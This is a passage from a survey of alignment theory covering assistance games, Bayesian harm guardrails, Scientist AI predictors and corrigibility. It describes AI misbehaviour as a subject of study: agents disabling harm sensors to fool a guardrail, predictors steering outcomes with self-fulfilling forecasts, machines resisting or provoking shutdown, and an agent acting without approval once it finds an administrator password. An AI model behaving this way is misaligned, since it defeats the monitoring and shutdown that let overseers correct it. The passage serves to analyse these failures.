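The same incentives can arise with groups. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, note that people with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system a reason to make them more alike. They suggest that a system could instead serve different people's values at different times. To evaluate an assistant that books restaurants for five friends, for example, one could count, after every ten dinners, how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food, and multiply all the counts together. An assistant that never booked one friend's favourite in the first ten dinners would score zero, whatever it did later.

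### Helping without a settled belief

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that an assistant can perform well on average in this case without ever learning what the person will want next.

The setting is an assistance game that lasts T rounds. The sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T can be anything, but it is fixed before the game begins. In each round the person sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant observes this reward but not what other responses would have earned.

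The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The person's policy, π_H, turns preferences into actions, and the assistant's, π_A, turns those actions into responses. The *α-assistance regret* is

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − total reward actually earned,

where the sum runs over all rounds and the maximum over all pairs of policies. With α = 1 this is ordinary regret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms achieve vanishing average regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the person and the assistant are guaranteed about 0.57 per round in the long run.

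Suppose someone wants coffee on some mornings and tea on others, in an unpredictable order, and puts out either a mug or a teacup. The assistant only has to learn to make coffee when it sees a mug and tea when it sees a teacup. It does not have to predict tomorrow's drink or hold any belief about the person's values. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant runs a separate copy of a standard learning procedure for each action the person can take, and each copy adjusts its response according to the rewards it receives. Identifiability is unnecessary because the assistant never tries to infer θ from the person's actions.

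### Why the factor is 1 − 1/e

With 20 preferences, 5 actions for the person and 10 for the assistant, there are about 10¹⁹ possible pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The policy fixes one response to each of the person's actions, so the person can choose the pair of action and response that best suits their current preference. Adding an option to a long menu helps no more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu, which makes efficient approximation possible.

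A simpler method than theirs shows where 1 − 1/e comes from. Suppose some menu of k options would satisfy every preference. Whatever is already on the designer's menu, at least one of those k options must satisfy 1/k or more of the remaining preferences. If the designer adds k options, each time choosing the one that satisfies the most remaining preferences, the share left unsatisfied is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is never more than 1/e. The menu therefore satisfies at least 1 − 1/e of the preferences.

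No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e in general unless RP = NP, which is widely doubted and would give fast randomised algorithms for many NP-hard problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this using the problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. They turn each item into a preference and each set into a response that satisfies the preferences in that set, and they give the person k signals. Any efficient learner that beat 1 − 1/e in this game would also solve an NP-hard covering problem. So the assistant may keep losing up to 37% of the achievable reward, however much data it has, because the best menu is too hard to compute.

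### How fast the regret falls

The assistant must also coordinate with the person. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both players, then carries out their own half. The assistant cannot see the plan, so it has to adapt each time the plan changes, which happens about √T times over T rounds. A standard learner that has to follow p changes loses about √(Tp), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T.

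If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the person can communicate each new policy through a short sequence of actions. The total loss over T rounds then grows like √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average loss per round takes 4 times as many rounds with the code and 16 times as many without it.

These rates can take many rounds to give a useful guarantee. If each player has ten actions, the bound without a code includes a factor of about 100, so it guarantees nothing until roughly 100 million rounds, even ignoring logarithms and other constants. With a code, that threshold falls to about 40,000 rounds.

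### Preferences that react to the past

The guarantee requires a sequence of preferences fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it can fail if preferences respond to what the players have done. One of their games has three possible preferences, but the person has only two signals, and the assistant earns 1 for naming the current preference. The rarest preference occurs in at most a third of the rounds, so in hindsight a code for the other two earns at least 2/3 per round on average. But during play, an adversary who knows the history can always choose a preference that the players will communicate correctly at most half the time. Their regret therefore grows by at least 1/6 per round on average.

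They state this result for ordinary regret, with α = 1. In this small game it does not contradict the approximate guarantee, since 0.63 × 2/3 is 0.42. But with ten preferences and nine signals, the code chosen in hindsight earns at least 0.9 per round. The approximate benchmark is then 0.57, which is more than the 0.5 the adversary can hold the players to.

Low regret can be misleading when a machine influences people, even though real people are not adversaries. Suppose an assistant shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten days and earns a reward of 800. For the preferences he had on those days, the best fixed rule would have left him alone on the first day and shown him conspiracy theories on the other nine, earning 910. The assistant's regret is therefore 110 and does not grow after the first day. Regret is measured with Bob's preferences taken as given, so it does not account for the assistant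 having produced them.

### What good average performance leaves out

Low average regret also does not protect against a single irreversible error. Over 100 million rounds, T^(3/4) is a million, so even ignoring its constants, the bound would allow the players to earn nothing in a million rounds. In the model, a disaster loses at most 1 unit, and the next round offers the same choices as before.

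The algorithms need a finite list of preferences, and their running time is polynomial in its length. They are fast for a list of a thousand but infeasible for the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in the Minecraft experiment described earlier. The person's range of actions also limits what the assistant can do. If someone has only five actions, the assistant can give at most five different responses, and the benchmark has the same restriction.

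The guarantee also requires the assistant to see how much reward it earned in every round. A thermostat might get this signal from a person's comfort rating, but an assistant that gives medical or financial advice may not find out for years whether the advice was good. If people report the reward themselves, they may miss something or judge the result by what the assistant persuaded them to want. People must also run the planning algorithm, which nobody would do unaided.

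### When both sides are learning

People adapt to an assistant while it adapts to them, so each has to learn about something that is also learning. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which such mutual learning settles down. They studied infinitely repeated games between Bayesian players who know their own payoffs and see one another's moves. If each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

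Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. It is realizability applied to other players. Kalai and Lehrer's proof uses a weaker property, absolute continuity, which Blackwell and Dubins had also assumed.

The condition is hard to meet because, as with Alice and Bob earlier, the best strategy may lie outside the class that the players consider. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose both players consider only strategies that cooperate until some chosen date, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about such strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so this class has a grain of truth. If the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best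 response can be a strategy outside the class. Starting in 1997, John Nachbar and others proved that no class of strategies with a grain of truth can combine certain properties.

Leike and colleagues found a very large class of strategies that works, containing every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. Their construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could try to refute the oracle by asking which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, then producing the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely.

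No computer can run such an oracle exactly. A program can approximate it more and more closely, but there is no way to tell at any stage how close the approximation is.

A grain of truth is enough for good forecasts but not always for good behaviour. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ, but neither knows the rules at the start. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The first player could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by playing the opposite of the first. Yet both can be Bayesians with a grain of truth, if each starts out believing that any departure from their routine will probably end all reward forever. They never test that belief, just as the machine in an earlier example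 never pulls its lever.

Leike and colleagues proved that players who use Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, converge to approximate equilibrium even in an unknown game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that Kalai and Lehrer's problem was slightly different, because it concerned ordinary Bayesians in a known repeated game. They solved that problem too and showed that players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, though all the players must share the same reflective oracle.

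Mutual learning can converge on a bad outcome for the person. Suppose the tea drinker from the earlier example wants coffee half the time and has come to believe that the assistant ignores whether they put out a mug or a teacup. They pick one at random, so the assistant has no reason to pay attention to the choice and always makes coffee. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone, but the person gets the right drink only half the time.

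In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. An agent that treats itself as part of the world can reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and can therefore cooperate in some ways that ordinary agents cannot. In the idealised theory, such agents form consistent predictions of one another. This depends on the agents having similar algorithms, which is more plausible for two copies of an AI system than for a machine and a person.

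### Whether a true utility function exists

All these models assume that a person has a reward function at each moment. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, the machine in an assistance game is trying to estimate a function that does not exist. The machine is uncertain only about which utility function the person has, so every hypothesis it considers would be false, however broad its prior.

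Someone may be unable to decide whether to become a doctor or a musician. If the two careers had equal utility for them, raising the doctor's salary by $100 a year would make them choose medicine. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that they had not placed the careers on a common scale.

Spizzirri combines this with two other problems. Data about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, and a powerful AI system changes the world in ways that alter what values mean. For example, saying yes may once have been enough for consent, but it no longer is if an assistant has cultivated a user's trust to get that yes. Spizzirri objects to any specification of values that stops responding to the process it governs. On this view, retraining a system regularly "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification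 is often adequate for a limited, monitored tool, and does not claim to have proved that no fixed specification could be enough.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that people have a single true reward function, but some guarantees assume much less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result allows preferences to change in every round. It still needs a single number for how good each round was, so it does not address Berlin's point about values that conflict at one moment.

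ParetoUD suggests a better reply: a designer could represent someone's values by several reward functions, one for each value, and allow only policies that score at least as well as inaction on all of them. The designer then wouldn't have to decide how much liberty to trade for equality. Spizzirri objects that choosing among several acceptable policies still requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or asking a human. But an arbitrary choice seems tolerable if every remaining policy is at least as good as inaction by every value that matters.

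The drawback is again that such a system could do little. On an online forum, it could correct spelling mistakes but could rarely remove a post, because almost any removal that makes users safer also takes away some freedom of expression.

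## Bounds on the probability of harm from Bayesian guardrails, from 2024

Unlike an assistant, a guardrail only decides whether to block an action that another system proposes, so it only needs to estimate the probability of harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that a guardrail reject an action if any plausible theory of how the world works predicts that it would cause major harm. The guardrail doesn't need to know which theory is true. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, it will block every action that the true theory predicts would cause major harm.

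Later that year, Bengio and colleagues proved theorems based on the rule. They compare the guardrail to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than that member's.

### When the data are independent

If any single theory could block an action, the guardrail would block everything, so it weighs theories by their plausibility. In the simplest version, it multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

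Suppose the true theory has posterior probability 0.6 and puts the risk at 2%, while a rival has probability 0.3 and puts it at 5%. The products of probability and risk are 0.012 and 0.015, so the guardrail uses the rival's 5%, which is safely above the true risk. But if the true theory has probability 0.1 and a risk of 50%, and the rival has probability 0.8 and a risk of 10%, the products are 0.05 and 0.08. The guardrail then uses 10%, which is far below the true risk.

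The bound cannot underestimate the probability of harm once the true theory is the most probable one. A rival theory with a smaller posterior can have a larger product of posterior and predicted probability of harm only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. If the data are independent, the theories are distinct and the true theory has positive prior weight, beliefs converge on the truth. The bound is therefore valid from some point on, but the theorem does not specify that point.

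### Keeping the truth in the set

Data from a machine that acts are not independent, so beliefs based on them may never converge. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that the true theory rarely loses much probability.

Let w be the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z probability p(z), and the learner's whole mixture of theories gives it m(z). By Bayes' rule the new posterior is w·p(z)/m(z). The average of its reciprocal, when z really comes from p, is

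Σ p(z) × m(z) / (w·p(z)) = Σ m(z) / w ≤ 1/w.

So 1/w never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Otherwise, an investor could profit on average by buying a stock whose price behaved this way and selling it if it reached 20 times the purchase price. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The δ bounds the chance of failure over the entire future, so the bound does not grow from day to day.

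The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. This total is at most 1, so a theory with a posterior of α or more always stays. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the set's highest harm estimate is at least the true probability of harm. The pessimistic agent of 2020 relied on a similar set.

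This bound does not require convergence or identifiability, and it covers actions that nobody has tried. For example, until someone pulls the lever described earlier, both hypotheses about it stay in the set. The guardrail therefore puts the risk at 100% and blocks pulling it, whether or not the lever is a trap.

Bengio and colleagues show that the lower bound on the true theory's posterior weight is essentially the best possible. In their example, the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and afterwards both predict the same fair coin. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.1, the true theory has a 5% chance of dropping to a posterior weight of about 0.0055 and staying there forever. The lower bound is 0.005, so a guardrail with α just below 0.005 still keeps the true theory.

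### The price of a small prior weight

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A false theory that predicts disaster can then block an action until the evidence against it is overwhelming. The table shows how high the odds against such a theory must be before the guardrail drops it, once the true theory has nearly all the probability.

| Prior weight of the true theory | α must be below | Odds needed to drop a false theory |
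|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.005 | 200 to 1 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.00005 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 20 million to 1 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² | 2.5 × 10³¹ to 1 |

The last row matters because Bengio suggested a simplicity prior, which gives roughly that weight to a theory whose description is a hundred bits long. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and a theory of the world would be much longer.

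When theories disagree about the data, the number of observations needed is manageable. If each observation multiplies or divides the odds by three, as in the earlier coin examples, 10 more favourable observations than unfavourable ones are enough for 1,024 theories, and 66 more are enough for the last row. A false theory that agrees with the truth about all the data never leaves the set. Choosing α is also difficult in practice, because a designer who does not know which theory is true does not know its prior weight either, unless all the theories have equal prior weight.

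### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten arms. Each arm has a random list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists.

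If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average, over many random bandits, of the best arm's mean reward. An arm whose mean is at the threshold therefore causes an explosion half the time, one whose mean is 1 unit lower about 16% of the time, and one whose mean is 2 units lower about 2.3% of the time. The agent prefers the arms most likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety.

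Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each for every guardrail. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated risk exceeded a limit C, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten arms.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Near zero for a strict limit, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages the risk over all theories | Zero for a strict limit, frequent for a looser one | Generally lower than with the true theory |
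| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Credible set, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

Perfect knowledge does not keep an agent safe if C, the limit on risk at each step, is too loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk of dying at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying overall. To keep the total risk below 1%, C would have to be about 0.0004.

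The size of the set explains much of the caution. Suppose an arm's mean reward is 2 units below the threshold, so its true risk is 2.3%. Under a theory in which one more of the arm's features adds to the reward, the risk is 16%, and the guardrail rejects the arm at C = 0.1. Each pull of an arm with the disputed feature shifts the log-odds between the two theories by ½ on average, so reaching odds of 20,000 to 1 takes about 20 such pulls. Only about half the arms have the feature, and many episodes would end before those odds were reached.

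The theorem guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is high enough at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. When α is above about 0.001, this limit is negative and guarantees nothing. In the experiment, the estimates were high enough much more often than the limit requires, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that a guardrail with a large α gives reliable protection. The experiment also gives the guardrail a list of theories that always includes the true one.

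### If the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what the harm variable means. In one, it means that harm occurred, and in the other, that harm was recorded. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so observing that data leaves their prior odds unchanged.

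If the recording of harm fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an action is 99% likely to cause harm, but the agent has disabled the sensor, so no harm is recorded. That record had a probability of 1% under the theory about real harm, but was nearly certain under the theory about recorded harm. Each such event multiplies the odds against the theory about real harm by about 100. Starting from even odds, three events raise the odds to about a million to one, and a guardrail with α = 0.00005 then drops that theory and stops counting hidden harm.

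Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first failure. The probability that the set contains both theories for as long as the recording has never failed approaches 1 as α approaches zero. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt without determining which theory is right.

This only works if the theory can identify an attempt at tampering in advance. Keeping every theory that fits the data also means that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful, however much data the guardrail has. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

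### If the true theory is missing

Both bounds assume realizability, which means that the list contains a correct theory of the world. An unsigned forum draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this makes them circular. To check the assumption, people would need to know that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what they wanted the guarantee to establish.

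The objection is right about the proof, but the guardrail can still be safe when the true theory is missing. Its estimate is high enough if some false theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as really occurs. But nothing ensures that such a theory stays in the set. The learner described earlier became almost certain, after 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, that the probability of heads was 3/4. A guardrail with α = 0.02 would keep only that hypothesis, so if tails means harm, it would estimate the risk at 25% when it is 50%.

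No real machine can calculate a posterior over all theories, so Bengio proposed training a neural network to approximate it, which introduces another source of error. If the network wrongly includes a theory that predicts harm, the guardrail is too cautious. If it leaves out a plausible theory, the guardrail can be confidently wrong about harm, and drawing more theories from the same network will not reveal the omission. Bengio suggested searching for theories with a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people had also missed. The guardrail must also search for the most alarming theory in the set for every action. An agent might also learn to propose actions for which the guardrail's estimate is wrong.

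### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A network that estimates harm might develop goals of its own and hide a danger on purpose. This is the main concern of Scientist AI, a programme set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and pursued by Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue formally that training is unlikely to produce such a network.

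In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from text in which every claim is attributed to its source, so it treats "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" as an observation but has to infer whether Ptolemy was right. They imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat those claims, but this predictor would mainly learn more about the people who made them.

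The training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, a condition called *consequence invariance*. A separate program withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by α or more (here α is a limit on added risk, not the cutoff for theories). Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69.

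Accuracy alone would not prevent steering. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor's published forecast sets the probability that it moves up, between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is then correct, so a predictor could drive the number to 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

Formally, consequence invariance means that swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely makes no difference. In this example, left and right are interchangeable, so an invariant predictor cannot favour 5 over −5. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it could still drive the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors that violate it.

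Someone or something must still choose among forecasts that would each come true if announced. They leave this choice to the program that releases answers, which must follow explicit, audited rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes removing the choice by publishing a set of probabilities. In its example, a company's chance of success matches the oracle's forecast if the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and is 0.4 if it announces nothing. Heitzig proposes publishing the smallest set that stays correct however readers narrow it down. Here that set includes 0.1 and 0.4 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.4 lower the probability to 0.1. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

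Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the upper end of such a set to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. If the event were a disaster instead of a success, the upper end would be 0.4 in one version and 0.9 in the other, so the two versions could lead to very different decisions.

### The chance that training goes wrong

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, A_safe. They group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every training step,

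P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound follows because the dangerous share of each band is never more than C_bad × R_shell. Training can move probability from one band to another, but the average over bands still can't exceed that limit. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. The bound holds throughout training, whether or not the predictor converges.

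Almost all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. For R_shell, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

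They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but the tiny number depends on it, and a neural network's errors are rarely independent. A predictor that had learned to treat flattering replies as harmless might make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. If one predictor in a million made this mistake, the share would be at least one in a million. Their more detailed argument allows for such patterns and treats predictors as points in a space with a dimension for nearly every possible question. In that space, a random error is very unlikely to fall mostly in the few dimensions that matter for harm. They concede that the argument is weaker if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

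The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but consequence invariance does not imply it. Such an accident would occur if some feature that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with being dangerous. Researchers could test for this by comparing predictors with the same loss. They could also train many networks and search for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a probability for any real system.

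### Safe according to the posterior

This theorem defines the harm a predictor would cause using the posterior rather than the real world. Suppose the data contain almost nothing about a chemical's toxicity, and the posterior puts the risk of releasing a recipe at 0.1% when it is really 30%. A predictor that reports 0.1% is honest, and its answer is not dangerous under the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore does not require the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do make that assumption, called realizability, but they use it to explain how the predictor learns about the world.

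They also need *guardrail adequacy*, the assumption that the ideal posterior, behind the same guardrail, would keep the total added risk below A_safe. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, the total is 10, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 2%. If guardrail adequacy fails, the bound probably becomes useless too, because the predictors closest to the posterior would be dangerous and R_shell could be close to 1.

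A separate result, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small, concerns the limit of training. As computation grows, the predictor's answers approach the posterior's, and the added risk approaches that of the ideal guardrail, which is below A_safe by adequacy. This result requires predictions to converge to the posterior for a fixed set of data, but it does not require beliefs to converge to the truth.

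| Result | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Convergence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data (2024) | True risk of an action, after an unknown date | Truth has positive prior weight, theories are distinct | Beliefs to the truth |
| Credible set (2024) | True risk of an action at all times, with probability 1 − δ | Truth has prior weight above α/δ | None |
| Every training step (2026) | Chance of a predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior | C_bad and R_shell are small | None |
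| Limit of training (2026) | Added risk according to the posterior | Guardrail adequacy | Predictions to the posterior |

The 2026 argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, manipulated data, adversarial questions or larger agents built around the predictor. It only partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might hold information that it cannot express in words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

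Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also leave open whether the posterior reflects the real hazards. Their predictor averages over the theories that fit the data. If a theory with a posterior probability of 1% predicts certain disaster and the rest predict none, the predictor puts the risk at 1%. The 2024 guardrail, with α = 0.00005, would instead keep that theory, put the risk at 100% and block the action. If no theory on the list includes the hazard, both guardrails will miss it.

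## Corrigibility that does not depend on learning human values, from 2025

If a guardrail misses a hazard, people can still limit the damage by switching the system off, provided that it lets them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design a machine that always would. They studied a machine with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its goal. The goal should lead the machine to

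- shut down when someone presses the button,
- do nothing to prevent people from pressing it,
- do nothing to cause them to press it,
- build other machines only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
- otherwise pursue its ordinary task.

They doubted that uncertainty about the goal, on which assistance games later relied, would be enough to make a machine corrigible. A machine that maximises people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

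### Indifference to the button

One simple design gives the machine its ordinary utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a separate shutdown utility, U_S, if someone does. If U_S is too low, the machine will try to prevent a press. If U_S is too high, it will try to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's *utility indifference*, which adds a correction to the shutdown utility. If the machine has taken action a and someone presses the button, it receives

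U_S + E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

On average this equals E[U_N | not pressed, a], the utility the machine expects if nobody presses the button. The machine therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is a fixed number, so the machine maximizes U_S by shutting down.

This design fails the fourth condition. Suppose the machine is writing software for construction equipment. The project is worth 100, and making the equipment stop on command would lower that value by 0.01. With the correction, whether or not the button is pressed, the outcome is worth 100 if the machine leaves that feature out and 99.99 if it includes it. The machine therefore leaves it out, no matter how dangerous the equipment would be after a shutdown.

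It also fails the third condition. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The machine can build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10 and the machine builds it. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second problem, but they saw the first problem as central to the method.

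Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the aim as a machine that neither causes nor prevents the pressing of a switch, and that also wants to preserve the switch. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that the agent has an incentive to protect, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In hostile universes, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

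### Five ranked objectives

In an assistance game, deference fades as the machine becomes surer of what people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the goal itself, so that it does not depend on the agent's beliefs about people. In the single-round version, the agent can wait for a person's approval, act without it, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. Its score is a weighted sum of five objectives:

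| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a list of other quantities, such as whether the power supply survives | 4 |
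| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order. Nayebi requires three gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. The example weights satisfy these conditions if B and c are both 1.

The gaps ensure that lower objectives cannot outweigh higher ones. The agent gains 20 points for deference by waiting instead of acting alone. The most it could lose by waiting is 10 points for truthfulness, 4 for impact and 2 for the task, or 16 in total. It therefore waits even if it is certain that the action is good. Telling the truth instead of lying gains 10 points and risks at most 6, and avoiding an impact of size 1 gains 4 and risks at most 2. Switch access needs no separate gap because, in this model, waiting never disables the switch.

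Nayebi proved that the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth, avoid unnecessary impact, and do the task as well as possible within those limits. This holds however often the person makes mistakes and whatever each side knows. In Garber and colleagues' example of code that may delete files, an assistant that always asked for approval without saying which type of code it had earned 1 on average, and the best pair of policies earned 7/4. Nayebi's agent can tell the person which type of code it has, so the person approves only the two good combinations and the average rises to 2.

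An agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm. In Nayebi's example, every action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes the person stops any action they expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The agent does not have to know what people value, but the guarantee depends on the person judging its proposals well.

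Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for deceiving people or blocking the switch, arguing that an agent with a reason to deceive would search for forms of deception that the penalty did not cover. Nayebi's penalties are too large for any task to outweigh, so an agent has no reason to deceive as long as the penalties cover every case.

### Accuracy on every history

If the agent has to learn the five objectives from data, its version of them will contain errors. Let U be the intended score and Û the learned one. Nayebi assumes that

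|Û(h) − U(h)| ≤ ε

for every history h, meaning every possible course of events in the game. If the agent also plans perfectly, the probability that it acts alone, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most 4Cε, where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the example weights, C is 1, so an error of at most 0.01 on every history limits the probability of failure to 4%.

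Nayebi's abstract describes ε as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error on any history, which is much stricter. Suppose the learned deference objective is correct except when the agent finds an administrator's password. In that case the objective gives +1 for acting alone and −1 for waiting, so the total score is wrong by 20 points. If this happens in one ordinary history in 100,000, the mean-squared error is 20²/100,000 = 0.004, and a test on 10,000 ordinary histories has a 90% chance of missing the fault. But the largest error is still 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and an agent that finds a password will act without asking.

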